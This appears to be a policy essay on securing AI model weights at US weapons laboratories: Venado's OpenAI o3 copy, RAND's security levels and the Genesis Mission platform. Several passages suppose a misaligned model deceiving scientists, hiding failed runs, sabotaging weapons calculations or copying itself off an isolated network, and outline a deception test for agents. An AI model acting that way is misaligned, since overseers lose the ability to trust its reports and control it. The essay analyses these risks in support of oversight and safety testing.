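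The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000) records that Judge James Parker called Lee's crime serious and said it deserved punishment. But he also apologised to Lee for the conditions in which the government had held him, and said that senior officials at the Justice and Energy departments had "embarrassed our entire nation". Parker never learned why they had insisted on jail, because the plea deal meant the government did not have to hand over documents that might have explained it.

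The government never charged Lee with espionage, and the FBI told the Senate that it had no direct evidence that Lee had passed secrets to another country. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a report on suspected Chinese nuclear espionage, describes the information in the files as not classified when Lee copied them, whereas Freeh testified that all of it was secret or confidential restricted data. On either account, the separation between open and classified computers depended on labels that did not reliably show what the files contained.

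The Attorney General's Review Team, which examined the investigation for the Justice Department, found in May 2000 that the FBI had mishandled most of it and that DOE staff had made "significant and material misrepresentations" to the FBI at the start. At the Senate hearing, Senator Richard Bryan pointed out that Lee had signed forms in April 1995 consenting to a search of his computers. Investigators could have found the files four years earlier, but they thought they needed a court order.

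The rules changed slowly. In 1999, a presidential panel under former senator Warren Rudman criticised DOE's security, and Congress created NNSA in response to such concerns. The panel also asked for better controls on high-performance computers. According to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000), "nothing happened" in the year that followed. By 2011, however, the red network had no physical connection to any other, which closed the route Lee had used between partitions. Lee's case probably contributed to that change, but how much is unclear.

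One early change for staff was a polygraph procedure for questioning scientists at Los Alamos. Lee's lawyer mentioned its recent introduction in a letter that Parker read out in court. DOE also set up a task force on racial profiling, which reported in January 2000. Lee's lawyers sought the report to support a claim that the government had singled him out. These measures suggest that staff were anxious, probably scientists of Chinese descent most of all.

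The same weakness could expose model weights. Lee had a clearance and a valid account, so neither vetting nor passwords would have stopped him. An AI agent running under an employee's account could have similar access, since it would normally have that employee's permissions. If a system relies on its users to identify classified data, it will rely on the agent too. Livermore's present rules would require two people to approve the transfer, but Lee's 1997 tape shows that such a review only helps if there is no other way to copy the data.

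### Open science on a new machine

Los Alamos and Livermore have both opened new supercomputers to unclassified research before moving them to classified work. Researchers used Roadrunner at Los Alamos, the first computer to reach a petaflop, to study subjects including HIV's evolutionary history, the structure of the universe and laser plasmas. A Stanford research centre ran a simulation on more than a million processor cores of Livermore's Sequoia at once, a record according to *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work*.

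El Capitan is the latest machine to go through this process. Livermore dedicated it in January 2025, and Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) reported that it would do classified work on the nuclear stockpile and run "a variety of other unspecified simulations". That July, *El Capitan System Readiness* (Bertsch and LeGendre, 2025) summarised the work needed to certify the machine as ready for the classified environment.

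An open period benefits the laboratory because its engineers can look for faults using programs they are free to discuss with suppliers and academics. Civilian users can run calculations too large for any machine normally available to them and publish the results.

But the period is short, and the owner decides when it ends. Researchers may spend months adapting a program to a computer and then lose access to it. Other groups cannot repeat the largest calculations without a comparable machine. This would be a particular problem for AI safety research, because researchers can learn little about a new model from tests on the previous one, and the machine may be unavailable by the time the new model arrives.

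Tuolumne partly solves this problem. It has the same architecture and type of processor as El Capitan, so programs written for one should run on the other, and it stays on the open side. Newswise lists drug discovery, climate change, fusion and astrophysics among its intended subjects. But it is much smaller. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives its theoretical peak speed as 288 petaflops, against 2,790 for El Capitan. Civilian users therefore have permanent access to about a tenth of the computing speed they could use briefly before.

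### Mission and Vision

Los Alamos is planning a similar pair, Mission and Vision. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Mission would run only classified work and replace the existing weapons machine Crossroads, while Vision would be available for unclassified research on materials, energy, biomedicine and national security. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both with Nvidia processors if Congress provides the money. The laboratory first expected both to be running in 2027, but NNSA (2026) now expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. NNSA also links the project to the Genesis Mission, the administration's plan to combine the national laboratories' computers and AI. Nvidia also names a third machine for Los Alamos, Veritas.

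Los Alamos designed Mission and Vision with AI in mind from the start. NNSA expects their processors to support AI agents as well as conventional simulations, and Los Alamos says Vision's AI capabilities will be similar to Mission's. This similarity could help independent safety researchers. A team on Vision could test the commercial version of a model on much the same hardware as the classified copy on Mission, so any difference in behaviour would be unlikely to come from the hardware.

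Both machines can also serve several groups of users at once. A safety team on Vision might therefore share the hardware with a national security project, and the team's access would depend on how Los Alamos divided the time between them.

Vision may not stay on the open side either. The laboratory says Vision will build on the success of Venado, which has moved to a classified network.

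## OpenAI's models on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos

In 2025 Los Alamos converted Venado, a supercomputer used for open science during its first year, into a classified machine running a commercial AI model. OpenAI supplied the model, including a copy of its weights. A classified network protects well against some kinds of theft but provides very little protection against others, and it keeps out most of the people who might want to test the model.

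### From open science to weapons research

Venado has 2,560 Nvidia chips that combine an ordinary processor with a graphics processor suited to AI. When it opened in 2024, staff talked about using AI for both public and classified research, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024). In its first year, researchers used it to study new materials, DNA and disease treatment, and the resilience of the electricity grid.

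On January 30, 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement with the U.S. national laboratories (*Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025). OpenAI would work with Microsoft to install o1 or another of its "o-series" models on Venado. These are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers at all three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, would share the system. OpenAI described Venado as a machine for research in fields such as materials science, renewable energy and astrophysics. It did not mention a classified network, but Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) did in an announcement the same day.

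In May, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security, carrying the weights of a newer model, o3, in locked metal briefcases. The journalist Joshua Keating, who visited Los Alamos the following January, describes the delivery in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

Keating dates Venado's move to the classified network to August. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was now running there, but said only that the move had happened "earlier this year." The date has some bearing on security because, if Keating is right, the weights spent about three months at Los Alamos before Venado joined the classified network.

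The laboratory said it had always planned the move, but Vox reports that the move cut off some research projects still under way, and gives this as a big reason for building Mission and Vision. In August 2025 the laboratory expected another AI machine for basic science, apparently Vision, in 2026. NNSA later gave dates of 2027 and 2028, which would leave civilian users without a replacement for well over a year.

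Los Alamos may have installed a newer model since, but it has not widely publicized one. Keating's article, from April 2026, still describes o3, and NNSA named no other model on Venado when it wrote about the laboratory's computers that July. Someone has to bring each new version or correction onto an isolated network, so if OpenAI fixes a safety problem in o3 for commercial customers, the copy at Los Alamos will keep the problem until someone delivers the fix.

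### Who controls the installed copy

Since the weights are on the laboratory's own machine, OpenAI's influence depends on the agreement, which the two sides announced without giving its terms.

OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" for nuclear security work. It did not explain who reviews them, whether it can refuse a use, or whether its ordinary usage policies apply. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, described later, was about terms of this kind. In January 2025 OpenAI described the laboratories' nuclear programme as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. By August the laboratory's list of uses included the ageing of plutonium. Officials later told Vox about simulating how a weapon with a chosen defect would explode, and Mike Lang, director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested that AI might help develop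 a less reactive high explosive. All of these uses could pass a careful review, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reviewed any of them.

It is also unclear who may inspect or alter the weights. Venado's administrators could probably read the files unless encryption prevents it, though the agreement may forbid them to. Keating writes that data from more than 1,000 US nuclear tests is now "training data for artificial intelligence". This could mean that the laboratory has retrained o3 on the data, that it trains models of its own, or that users give o3 old test records to read. Of these, only retraining would change o3's weights, and it would produce a model that OpenAI's safety tests had never covered. The retrained weights might also contain restricted data, in which case the government would probably classify them and OpenAI could not take them back to its offices.

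On safety testing, OpenAI said that its researchers with security clearances would be available for consultations. It had already worked with Los Alamos on whether its models could help someone create a biological weapon, and it expected further work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These are capability evaluations, and neither organisation mentioned an alignment evaluation of the copy on Venado when announcing the project. There may have been none, or it may be secret.

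The staff Keating met were not very worried about AI. Geoff Fairchild, the deputy director of the AI office, could not remember discussing with colleagues how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe. That is weak evidence about testing, since people can doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe and still check its work carefully. Perhaps more important, Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at the laboratory, said demand for the model was overwhelming from the start and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". That dependence would make the model harder to withdraw if a test went badly.

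### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for how well an organisation protects its model weights comes from the research organisation RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could use each one. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the most capable attacker a system should be able to stop.

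| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; a programme against insider threats |
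| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their routine operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The most capable states in the few operations they care about most | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

An organisation has to meet every lower level before it can claim a higher one. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, because a thief needs only one route that works. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and thought companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

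The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some wanted to limit it to a few dozen at most. The levels are therefore a useful vocabulary, but the upper ones are informed guesses. The levels also cover only theft, so a system could reach SL5 and still be vulnerable to sabotage.

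### What isolation protects against

Venado's network appears to be isolated from the outside world, which is the best-known feature of SL5. Isolation alone does not put Venado at SL5, which also requires, among other things, as much protection as the most closely held Top Secret material receives and strict limits on suppliers. Los Alamos describes the network only as classified.

Isolation helps most against outside hackers. Someone who steals a password can't use it to log in over the internet, and software flaws are much harder to exploit from a distance. But RAND includes digital access to isolated networks among its 38 routes of attack, and notes that attackers have breached Iran's nuclear programme and several US intelligence agencies. Such attacks often require someone to carry something in, and RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

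Insiders are already within the security boundary. Los Alamos vets them more thoroughly than a company could, but Wen Ho Lee, who copied nuclear weapons data onto portable tapes there, had been vetted too. The access each account grants matters more than vetting. Most Venado users type questions into a chat window from their desks, which does not give them the models' weights, so administrators are a greater risk.

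A limit on the speed of outgoing data can help with both. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the machine holding them can send out only one megabit per second, copying the weights would take about three months, but the machine could still send roughly 20,000 words of text every second. RAND's experts argued over whether such limits are practical, and Los Alamos has not said whether Venado has one.

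Isolating Venado does little to protect it from faults already present in the equipment when it arrives. Venado's chips, software and AI model all come from companies, and the laboratory accepts them because it needs them. If someone had tampered with o3 during training, the armed guards would still have delivered the tampered version.

The biggest gap is that copies of the weights exist elsewhere. OpenAI sold access to o3 commercially, so it had to keep the weights on computers that served customers. A sensible thief would ignore Los Alamos and look for the least protected copy. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, which would fail even SL2. The ideas behind a model are even harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up report, points out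 that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

The classified network mainly protects the laboratory's secrets rather than o3's weights, which also exist elsewhere. It would do much more to protect the weights of a version held only at Los Alamos, such as one retrained on nuclear test data.

The model could also be an insider threat. If misaligned, it might try to copy itself out of the network or sabotage the research it was helping with. Isolating the network makes escape much harder but doesn't prevent sabotage, and fewer people could notice a subtly wrong calculation about plutonium on a classified machine.

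### New standards and laws

The most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into working rules comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security specialists. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes something like a private weapons laboratory. The whole AI development network is cut off from the outside. Within it, the weights are kept in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only approved and digitally signed code can run and the hardware limits how much data can leave. Two people must approve some critical operations.

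The draft concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and chips with better built-in protection, so that companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet their staff adequately without government help, which Los Alamos has decades of practice doing. But Venado's design predates the standard, and a laboratory cannot add security features to finished chips. The draft also counts misaligned AI as an insider threat but leaves specific measures against it to later versions.

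In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the original RAND study, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Government policy has moved in the same direction, though mostly for the Pentagon. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres serving the military and intelligence agencies.

Congress added requirements in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. The most relevant part, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to create a security framework for AI that the Pentagon acquires, including model weights. The framework must cover insiders, supply chains, tampering and theft. Contractors that handle the most capable systems will have to protect them about as well as the government protects its own national security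 systems. The secretary must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development, which gives companies an argument for lighter rules.

Several other sections of the act deal with AI security:

- Section 1512 requires a security policy for all AI used within the Pentagon, covering dangers such as poisoned training data and unauthorised access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The department had until August 31, 2026 to report to Congress on its current practices and their gaps, as the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* explains.
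- Section 6601 tells the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025)). The job goes to the agency's AI Security Center, which Lawfare notes had gained a basis in statute only a year earlier.

Section 1513 does not obviously apply to Venado, because the Department of Energy owns the machine and the section covers AI acquired by the Department of Defense. It might have an indirect effect. If the Pentagon buys a model from OpenAI, the company may have to secure its own copy of that model's weights to the Pentagon's standard, which would help protect the copies outside Los Alamos. The NSA's guidance could also be useful to a weapons laboratory, but the laboratory would not have to follow it.

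The act's security provisions mainly address foreign attackers. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) argues that several of them could also help against misaligned AI, which might make military systems less reliable and weaken human command over them. Apollo tests models for this sort of behaviour. The argument has some merit, since continuous monitoring could catch a misbehaving model as well as a spy, but only if the people monitoring look for both.

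### The danger of a misread intrusion

Jacob Wentz's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* argues that putting company AI inside weapons laboratories might also make cyberattacks more dangerous. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published it.

Wentz starts with the less restricted computers around the classified networks, where laboratories prepare data, train models and work with companies. Foreign states already try to steal AI technology from US firms, and one might break into these computers purely to steal commercial AI. The United States could mistake the theft for reconnaissance of its nuclear forces, and might then retaliate more quickly and severely than it would over industrial espionage.

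Wentz acknowledges that the same prospect could deter attackers. A government willing to steal from an AI company may hesitate if the theft could look like preparation for a nuclear attack. But this deterrent works only if attackers know what they are breaking into, and hackers who use stolen passwords to move from one system to the next may not know.

Wentz gives no example of an intrusion that anyone has misread in this way, so the argument rests on plausibility. It also applies less to Venado than to the open machines nearby. Anyone who breaks into a classified network that holds weapons data has attacked a nuclear target, whatever the intruder wanted, and the United States would be right to take it seriously. The AI model adds to the danger only if it gives somebody a new reason to break in, and o3 gives them only a weak one because they could steal a copy elsewhere.

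If a laboratory holds a model that is unavailable elsewhere, the classified network gives it real protection, but a thief who wants the model has to attack that network. Keeping an unreleased company model on an open laboratory machine would probably be the worst arrangement, because it would attract thieves to a weapons laboratory without the protection of the classified side. For a model like o3, moving it to the classified network probably reduces the danger of a misunderstanding slightly, because it leaves less for a commercial thief to find on the open side.

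Wentz also sees benefits for defence, including simulations that find faults in the nuclear stockpile early. These benefits come from using AI in general, so they do not show that a laboratory has to mix company projects with its own on the less restricted systems, where most of the risk arises.

### Testing a model behind the boundary

An alignment evaluator needs deep access to the model, logs of real use, computing power and freedom to publish. Moving o3 onto a classified network affected each of these differently.

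The move did not reduce outside researchers' access to o3's weights, because OpenAI had not released them. A university could only send the model questions and study the answers. The move may have created an opportunity to study the weights inside Los Alamos, which has scientists with clearances, one of the world's faster computers and the weights on site. Few organisations other than OpenAI can match that combination. Strict security does not rule out this kind of research, and Thiergart and colleagues expect researchers who study a model's internal workings to do so inside the weight enclaves. Whether Los Alamos may do it depends on an agreement that outsiders have not seen.

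Outsiders cannot see logs of real use, which would show whether the model cuts corners on long technical tasks or tells weapons scientists what they want to hear. OpenAI has probably lost routine access to them too. A company can normally monitor its own servers for misuse, but here OpenAI would have to send someone with a clearance. Visitors cannot even try the model casually. Vox reports that officials would not let Keating question it.

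Civilian researchers lost their computing time on Venado but can use other machines. A safety team inside the laboratory would have to compete with weapons scientists for time on Venado, which is already in heavy demand.

Freedom to publish mostly disappears, and reviewers would probably never release a transcript that mentions real weapons work.

Outsiders can still test the commercial version of o3, but over time the results become less reliable as a guide to the copy on Venado. OpenAI can change the commercial version, while the isolated copy stays the same until someone replaces it. If OpenAI withdraws the commercial version and Los Alamos keeps using its copy, outsiders will have no version left to test.

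The laboratory could make up some of this loss without revealing secrets by disclosing which model it runs, whether it has retrained it and whether it has removed any of OpenAI's filters. It could also run a published set of alignment tests on the classified copy, using invented situations unrelated to weapons, and release only the scores. Reviewers would then have to check one page of numbers rather than thousands of conversations. Outsiders could compare the scores with those of the commercial model, and a large difference would show that the two were no longer the same. But a model that behaves well in invented situations may behave differently in real weapons work, and only someone with access to the logs could check that.

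## The Genesis Mission's platform for open and classified research

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, aims to join the computers, data and robotic laboratories of all 17 DOE national laboratories into a single AI system for scientists. OpenAI's agreement with Los Alamos, by comparison, covered one computer. The 17 include the three weapons laboratories, and universities, companies and other government departments also take part. Trump's order contains detailed security instructions but none on checking whether the platform's AI systems behave as intended. DOE has since published safety advice for research teams, but the advice does not require anyone to test for misaligned behaviour or report it.

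### What the executive order requires

The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) requires the Secretary of Energy to set up and run the American Science and Security Platform, which combines supercomputers, cloud computing, AI models, scientific data and automated laboratories. The Secretary makes most of the rules. The platform must meet security requirements that suit its "national security and competitiveness mission", including rules on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity. The Secretary must also ensure "the highest standards of vetting" for users and set "uniform and stringent" processes for giving outside collaborators access to the platform's data, models or computers.

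Under the same order, the Secretary writes standard agreements for sharing data and models, and policies on licensing and trade secrets. The trade-secret policy could affect safety testing, because a company might claim that a finding about how its model works is a trade secret.

The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has a looser role than the Secretary, who controls access to the platform. The order calls the adviser's role "general leadership". The adviser coordinates the participating agencies, issues guidance to keep the work in line with national objectives, and expands the Secretary's list of scientific problems for the platform. The adviser could issue guidance on testing AI agents, but the order does not call for any.

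Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) point out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that the order cannot create new funding or legal authority, and that it directs only DOE to take specific actions. It leaves every agency's existing legal powers unchanged, so NNSA can still set separate policies for the weapons laboratories. It also gives nobody a right they could enforce in court, so a researcher whose application DOE rejects could not use the order to challenge the decision.

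The Secretary must report to the president within a year of the order, and annually after that. Safety is not among the six things the order requires the report to describe.

| The report must describe | Would a safety problem show up? |
|---|---|
| The platform's operational status and capabilities | Perhaps, if the problem put a system out of service |
| Progress in linking laboratories and sharing computers, data and facilities | Probably not |
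| Who is using the platform, including students, and their training | No, though it would show how many people have access |
| Research results, including publications and prototypes | Only if a team had studied the problem and published |
| Partnerships with companies, and any commercial products | It might show which companies are involved, but not how their models behave |
| Any further legal powers or support the Secretary needs | Only if the Secretary asked for the power or money to deal with it |

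If an AI agent on the platform deceived the scientists using it, the Secretary could omit the deception from the report and still cover all six required items. The report goes to the president through the science adviser and the budget director, and the order does not require anyone to publish it.

### Safety guidance since the order

The Department of Energy (DOE) has divided the work on the platform among five teams, one of which is responsible for models. DOE's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, lists safety, robustness and scientific validity among the qualities that this team's tests should measure. But it sets no pass mark and does not explain what happens to a model that does badly. The team also supplies the models it tests, so its testing is not independent safety research.

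The Department of Energy's online guide to AI agents for Genesis teams recommends giving an agent as little autonomy as the task allows, and starting with a task in which the agent can read files but not change them. Before a team relies on an agent, the agent should have an owner, documented permissions and evidence from an evaluation. If the agent does something unexpected, the team should stop it, save the logs, check what it did, and reduce its permissions before trying again.

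This is sensible advice for a single team, but the guide does not ask the team to tell DOE what happened. For security problems, it refers teams to their own institution's procedure. If agents at two universities both concealed failed experiments, each team might fix its own agent without anyone learning that the same thing had happened twice. A companion DOE page, *AI Security and Safety*, lists nine questions to ask before connecting an agent to data or tools, and states that it does not replace an institution's own requirements.

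Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's July 2026 slides, *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation*, summarise recommendations from a working meeting on Genesis agents. The recommendations sort agents into four levels of autonomy. An agent that searches the literature would need a log of its actions, a spending limit and a list of permitted tools. One that controls laboratory instruments would also need a kill switch and monitoring that does not depend on the agent's own reports.

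The meeting also recommended that every serious run leave a record of the agent's plans, actions and errors, and of any human intervention. Evaluators would judge how the agent reached its answer, including whether it could recover from a failure "without hiding changed assumptions". That comes close to an alignment evaluation. The records are so far only a recommendation, but if DOE required them and let outsiders read them, they would also give outside testers the logs of real use that they usually lack.

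### The platform in late 2026

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* describes a platform with open, restricted and classified environments. The platform should be able to train models with up to a trillion parameters (the numbers in a model's weights) and run hundreds of agents on long scientific tasks. DOE wants the same software to support agents on open and classified systems. It also plans to offer commercial reasoning models that DOE and NNSA have adapted to their own work, which may behave differently from the versions on sale.

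Users will have a single way to sign in, but many organisations will still decide what they can access. Each group that supplies data will still control access to it under a contract with the platform, according to a presentation from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). Every data set, model and agent will have a card describing it. The computing centres also have their own rules. As of late 2024, the policy at NERSC, an open DOE centre in California, barred work with a military or defence end use. If that rule still applies, a defence project with Genesis support could not run there.

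The American Science Cloud is the open part of the platform that researchers can already use. It connects AI models, data and computers across the laboratories. DOE also presents it as a step towards a national computing reserve that would provide extra capacity in a crisis, but has not explained whose work would have to wait if the reserve were used.

DOE showed the platform in a pre-recorded video on July 22, 2026. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that the first 278 teams to win funding, from 342 institutions, would get access. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who leads the Genesis Mission, said it had received more than 5,000 proposals, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

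Companies supply much of the technology through a consortium that DOE set up in February 2026. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 of them committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. These contributions help researchers who could not otherwise afford the models. But a safety team on the platform may be testing a model that its developer donated, and a developer unhappy with the results might give less next time.

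By August more than 15 agencies had joined, including the Pentagon, NASA and the Department of Homeland Security, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). The platform's list of scientific challenges grew from 26 to 33, and the new ones include national security. It is unclear which environments the Pentagon's researchers will use, or whether their work will compete with civilian projects for the same machines. NIST, the US standards body, has also joined to develop agents that defend against cyberattacks. Neither that role nor the executive order puts CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST, in charge of checking the platform's models.

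### A university team tests an agent for deception

Suppose a university team wants to know whether an AI agent that runs scientific simulations will lie about its work. The team gives the agent a task it cannot finish within its computing budget, then compares the agent's report with a log of its actions to see whether it hid a failed run or claimed to have done checks it had skipped. DOE has documented more of the process the team would follow in the open environment than in the classified one.

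| Step | Open environment | Classified environment |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Documented | Unknown |
| Vetting | Procedure documented, criteria unknown | Clearance and need to know documented, any further checks unknown |
| Model access | Documented for sending a model questions; unknown who approves weights | Unknown |
| Data handling | Partly documented | Classification rules documented, rules for test logs unknown |
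| Publication | Acknowledgement documented, any prior review unknown | Classification review documented, other approvals unknown |

#### The open environment

The team must win Genesis funding before it can get an account, according to American Science Cloud's *Getting Started*, and only teams in the programme's first phase can currently get access. The Department of Energy (2026) told applicants that a first-phase project receives $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months. The project must demonstrate a research workflow that uses AI and evaluate what advantage the AI brings.

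A deception test fits these terms badly. DOE invited proposals on 21 topics, such as fusion, critical minerals and the electricity grid. The topics closest to alignment were probably AI for scientific reasoning and cybersecurity for AI-driven research. According to the Livermore slides, off-the-shelf tools and generic benchmarks will not win. A fusion project that used an agent and checked the agent's honesty would have had a better chance than a project on honesty alone. The team could instead join an already funded project, since the project's lead scientist can approve new members.

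Once the project has an award, the lead scientist fills in a questionnaire about the resources it needs and waits for DOE to approve access to the models. Each member then applies for an account, using a login from a DOE laboratory or creating a new one. Reviewers accept or reject the application, and the lead scientist separately decides whether to admit the person to the project. The instructions do not list the reviewers' criteria, so a foreign researcher cannot tell from them whether nationality affects the decision.

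Approved members use AI models through the Model Access Gateway, a service that passes on their questions and returns the answers. In its video, the Department of Energy (DOE) promised that users could pick a model, generate a key and start work with "no waiting on procurement". DOE's *Codex CLI* (2026), a reference card, shows how to connect OpenAI's coding agent to the gateway in a few steps.

DOE's documents are inconsistent about what else the gateway can do. American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists agent workflows and model evaluations among its services. In late October 2026, however, American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)* described both as planned but not yet active. The team would have to bring its own software for running and scoring the test. This is a modest obstacle, because a deception test of this kind needs only a model that answers questions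 and a reliable record of the agent's actions.

Looking inside the model is harder because the gateway does not provide access to the weights. DOE's guide does mention ExaServe, software that lets a team run its own copy of a model across a supercomputer. The team would need computing time at a supported site, specialist staff, "approved model weights", and a plan for monitoring the model and shutting it down. With an openly available model, the team could then look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. The guide does not explain who approves the weights.

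The team must also check that it may use its data with the particular service, because permission to use a model does not cover every data set. Invented data would avoid most of these problems. For sensitive material, American Science Cloud's *Webinar Q&A* describes plans for separate enclaves. A harder problem is that a model's developer might be able to see the questions that pass through the gateway. The developer might then recognise the test, or later train a model on it, which would make the test less informative.

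If the agent lies, a tester needs to repeat the experiment under the same conditions to find out how often it does so. DOE's general advice to reduce the agent's permissions before trying again would change those conditions. The team would be wise to agree on repeat runs with its institution beforehand.

DOE evidently expects Genesis teams to publish. American Science Cloud's *Acknowledgement Policy* asks them to credit the programme in their publications. It does not require them to get approval before publishing, though the award terms or a supplier's contract could. NSDD-189, the Reagan-era policy on open research, would favour publication.

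#### The classified environment

Suppose the team wants to know whether the agent behaves the same way on classified work. According to DOE's guide to agents, NNSA is still rolling out its own onboarding procedure, and the American Science Cloud's published instructions do not cover the classified side. The team's members would have to hold clearances and have a need to know. It is uncertain whether a university project could qualify, which models it could use, or whether it could get permission to test them for deception.

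Even if the team got access, its logs might be classified, and its findings would then need a review like the one at Livermore. The team's easiest option might be to develop the test in the open environment and ask a cleared employee to run it. The team would have to trust that person to follow its method, and it might never see the conversations behind the scores.

### The civilian route to public computing

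The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a pilot programme that gives researchers computing power for AI work. The National Science Foundation leads it, with contributions from other agencies and companies. When the foundation launched the pilot in January 2024, it included safe, secure and trustworthy AI among the first research topics. A project on deceptive agents would fit that topic without having to be presented as fusion research.

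The programme is open to a wider range of applicants than the American Science Cloud. In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) say it serves researchers, teachers, students, non-profit organisations and some small businesses. It had 26 corporate and non-profit partners when they wrote. Government machines, including DOE's at Oak Ridge, provide some of the computing, and companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia donate cloud credits. So the civilian route also relies partly on DOE and AI suppliers.

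ACCESS, a separate National Science Foundation programme that allocates time on research computers, shows how vetting can work on civilian machines. Under ACCESS's *Allocations Policies*, a committee reviews proposals, and staff at each computing site approve requests to use their machines. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* lets the organisations that grant access, the sites and the project's lead scientist suspend a user. Users also may not let automated processes use their accounts unless they started those processes themselves. A researcher may presumably run an agent, but the rule is less clear if that agent starts others.

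The civilian route gives a team computing power to run any openly available model whose licence allows it. The team would then have the model's weights, whereas on the Genesis platform it is easier to send questions to a company's model. The company's model may be more capable and more widely used, so it is useful to test both with the weights and by sending questions.

Data handling depends largely on the site, both on civilian machines and on the Genesis platform. Publication is simpler on NAIRR than on Genesis, because NAIRR has no classified environment.

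The main weakness of NAIRR is its size. Nagar and Eaves calculated that its computing power was equivalent to about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and judged this probably too little for the whole US research community. That may be plenty for a single deception test, but a team running thousands of long experiments would be competing with everyone else for limited capacity.

### The dispute over a single platform

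Supporters of the Genesis platform argue that it will give small institutions tools that only large ones could otherwise afford. Brian Spears, its technical director, told FedScoop that it "levels the playing field". He has also said that researchers would otherwise build separate AI systems. A common system also has a security advantage, because DOE could set one standard for outside users and cut off a suspicious account everywhere at once. Sokhansanj and Arnold think the government will also benefit by learning more about how AI changes research and how to govern it.

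In *The Genesis Mission has a security problem*, Ian Lee supports the platform's aims but argues that its security has fallen behind. The laboratories used to isolate their supercomputers or admit only a small group of vetted researchers. Genesis connects those machines to commercial clouds, outside companies and AI agents. A job may now cross several organisations' systems, which makes it harder to know who is using a machine and what they are allowed to do. An attacker could also tamper with the open-source software that AI researchers share, and use it to get onto a government machine.

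Lee adds that the laboratories lack the staff and monitoring to spot unusual behaviour among so many users, and that nobody is clearly responsible when a problem involves several partners. Lee works for a company that sells security services to the government, and does not describe a breach of the platform. But the criticism about responsibility fits DOE's guidance, which refers security incidents to each team's institution. The current limit on accounts reduces the number of users to monitor for now, but DOE intends to admit more people.

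NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (2024) provides security guidance specifically for supercomputers. It divides a site into four zones: login, administration, computation, and data storage. Each zone can have its own protections, so a site can check users carefully when they log in without slowing down a large simulation. This helps keep an ordinary user away from stored model weights, for example. But the guidance mainly covers the inside of one installation, whereas the Genesis platform connects many. Lee argues that official guidance in general has yet to catch up with AI work on this scale.

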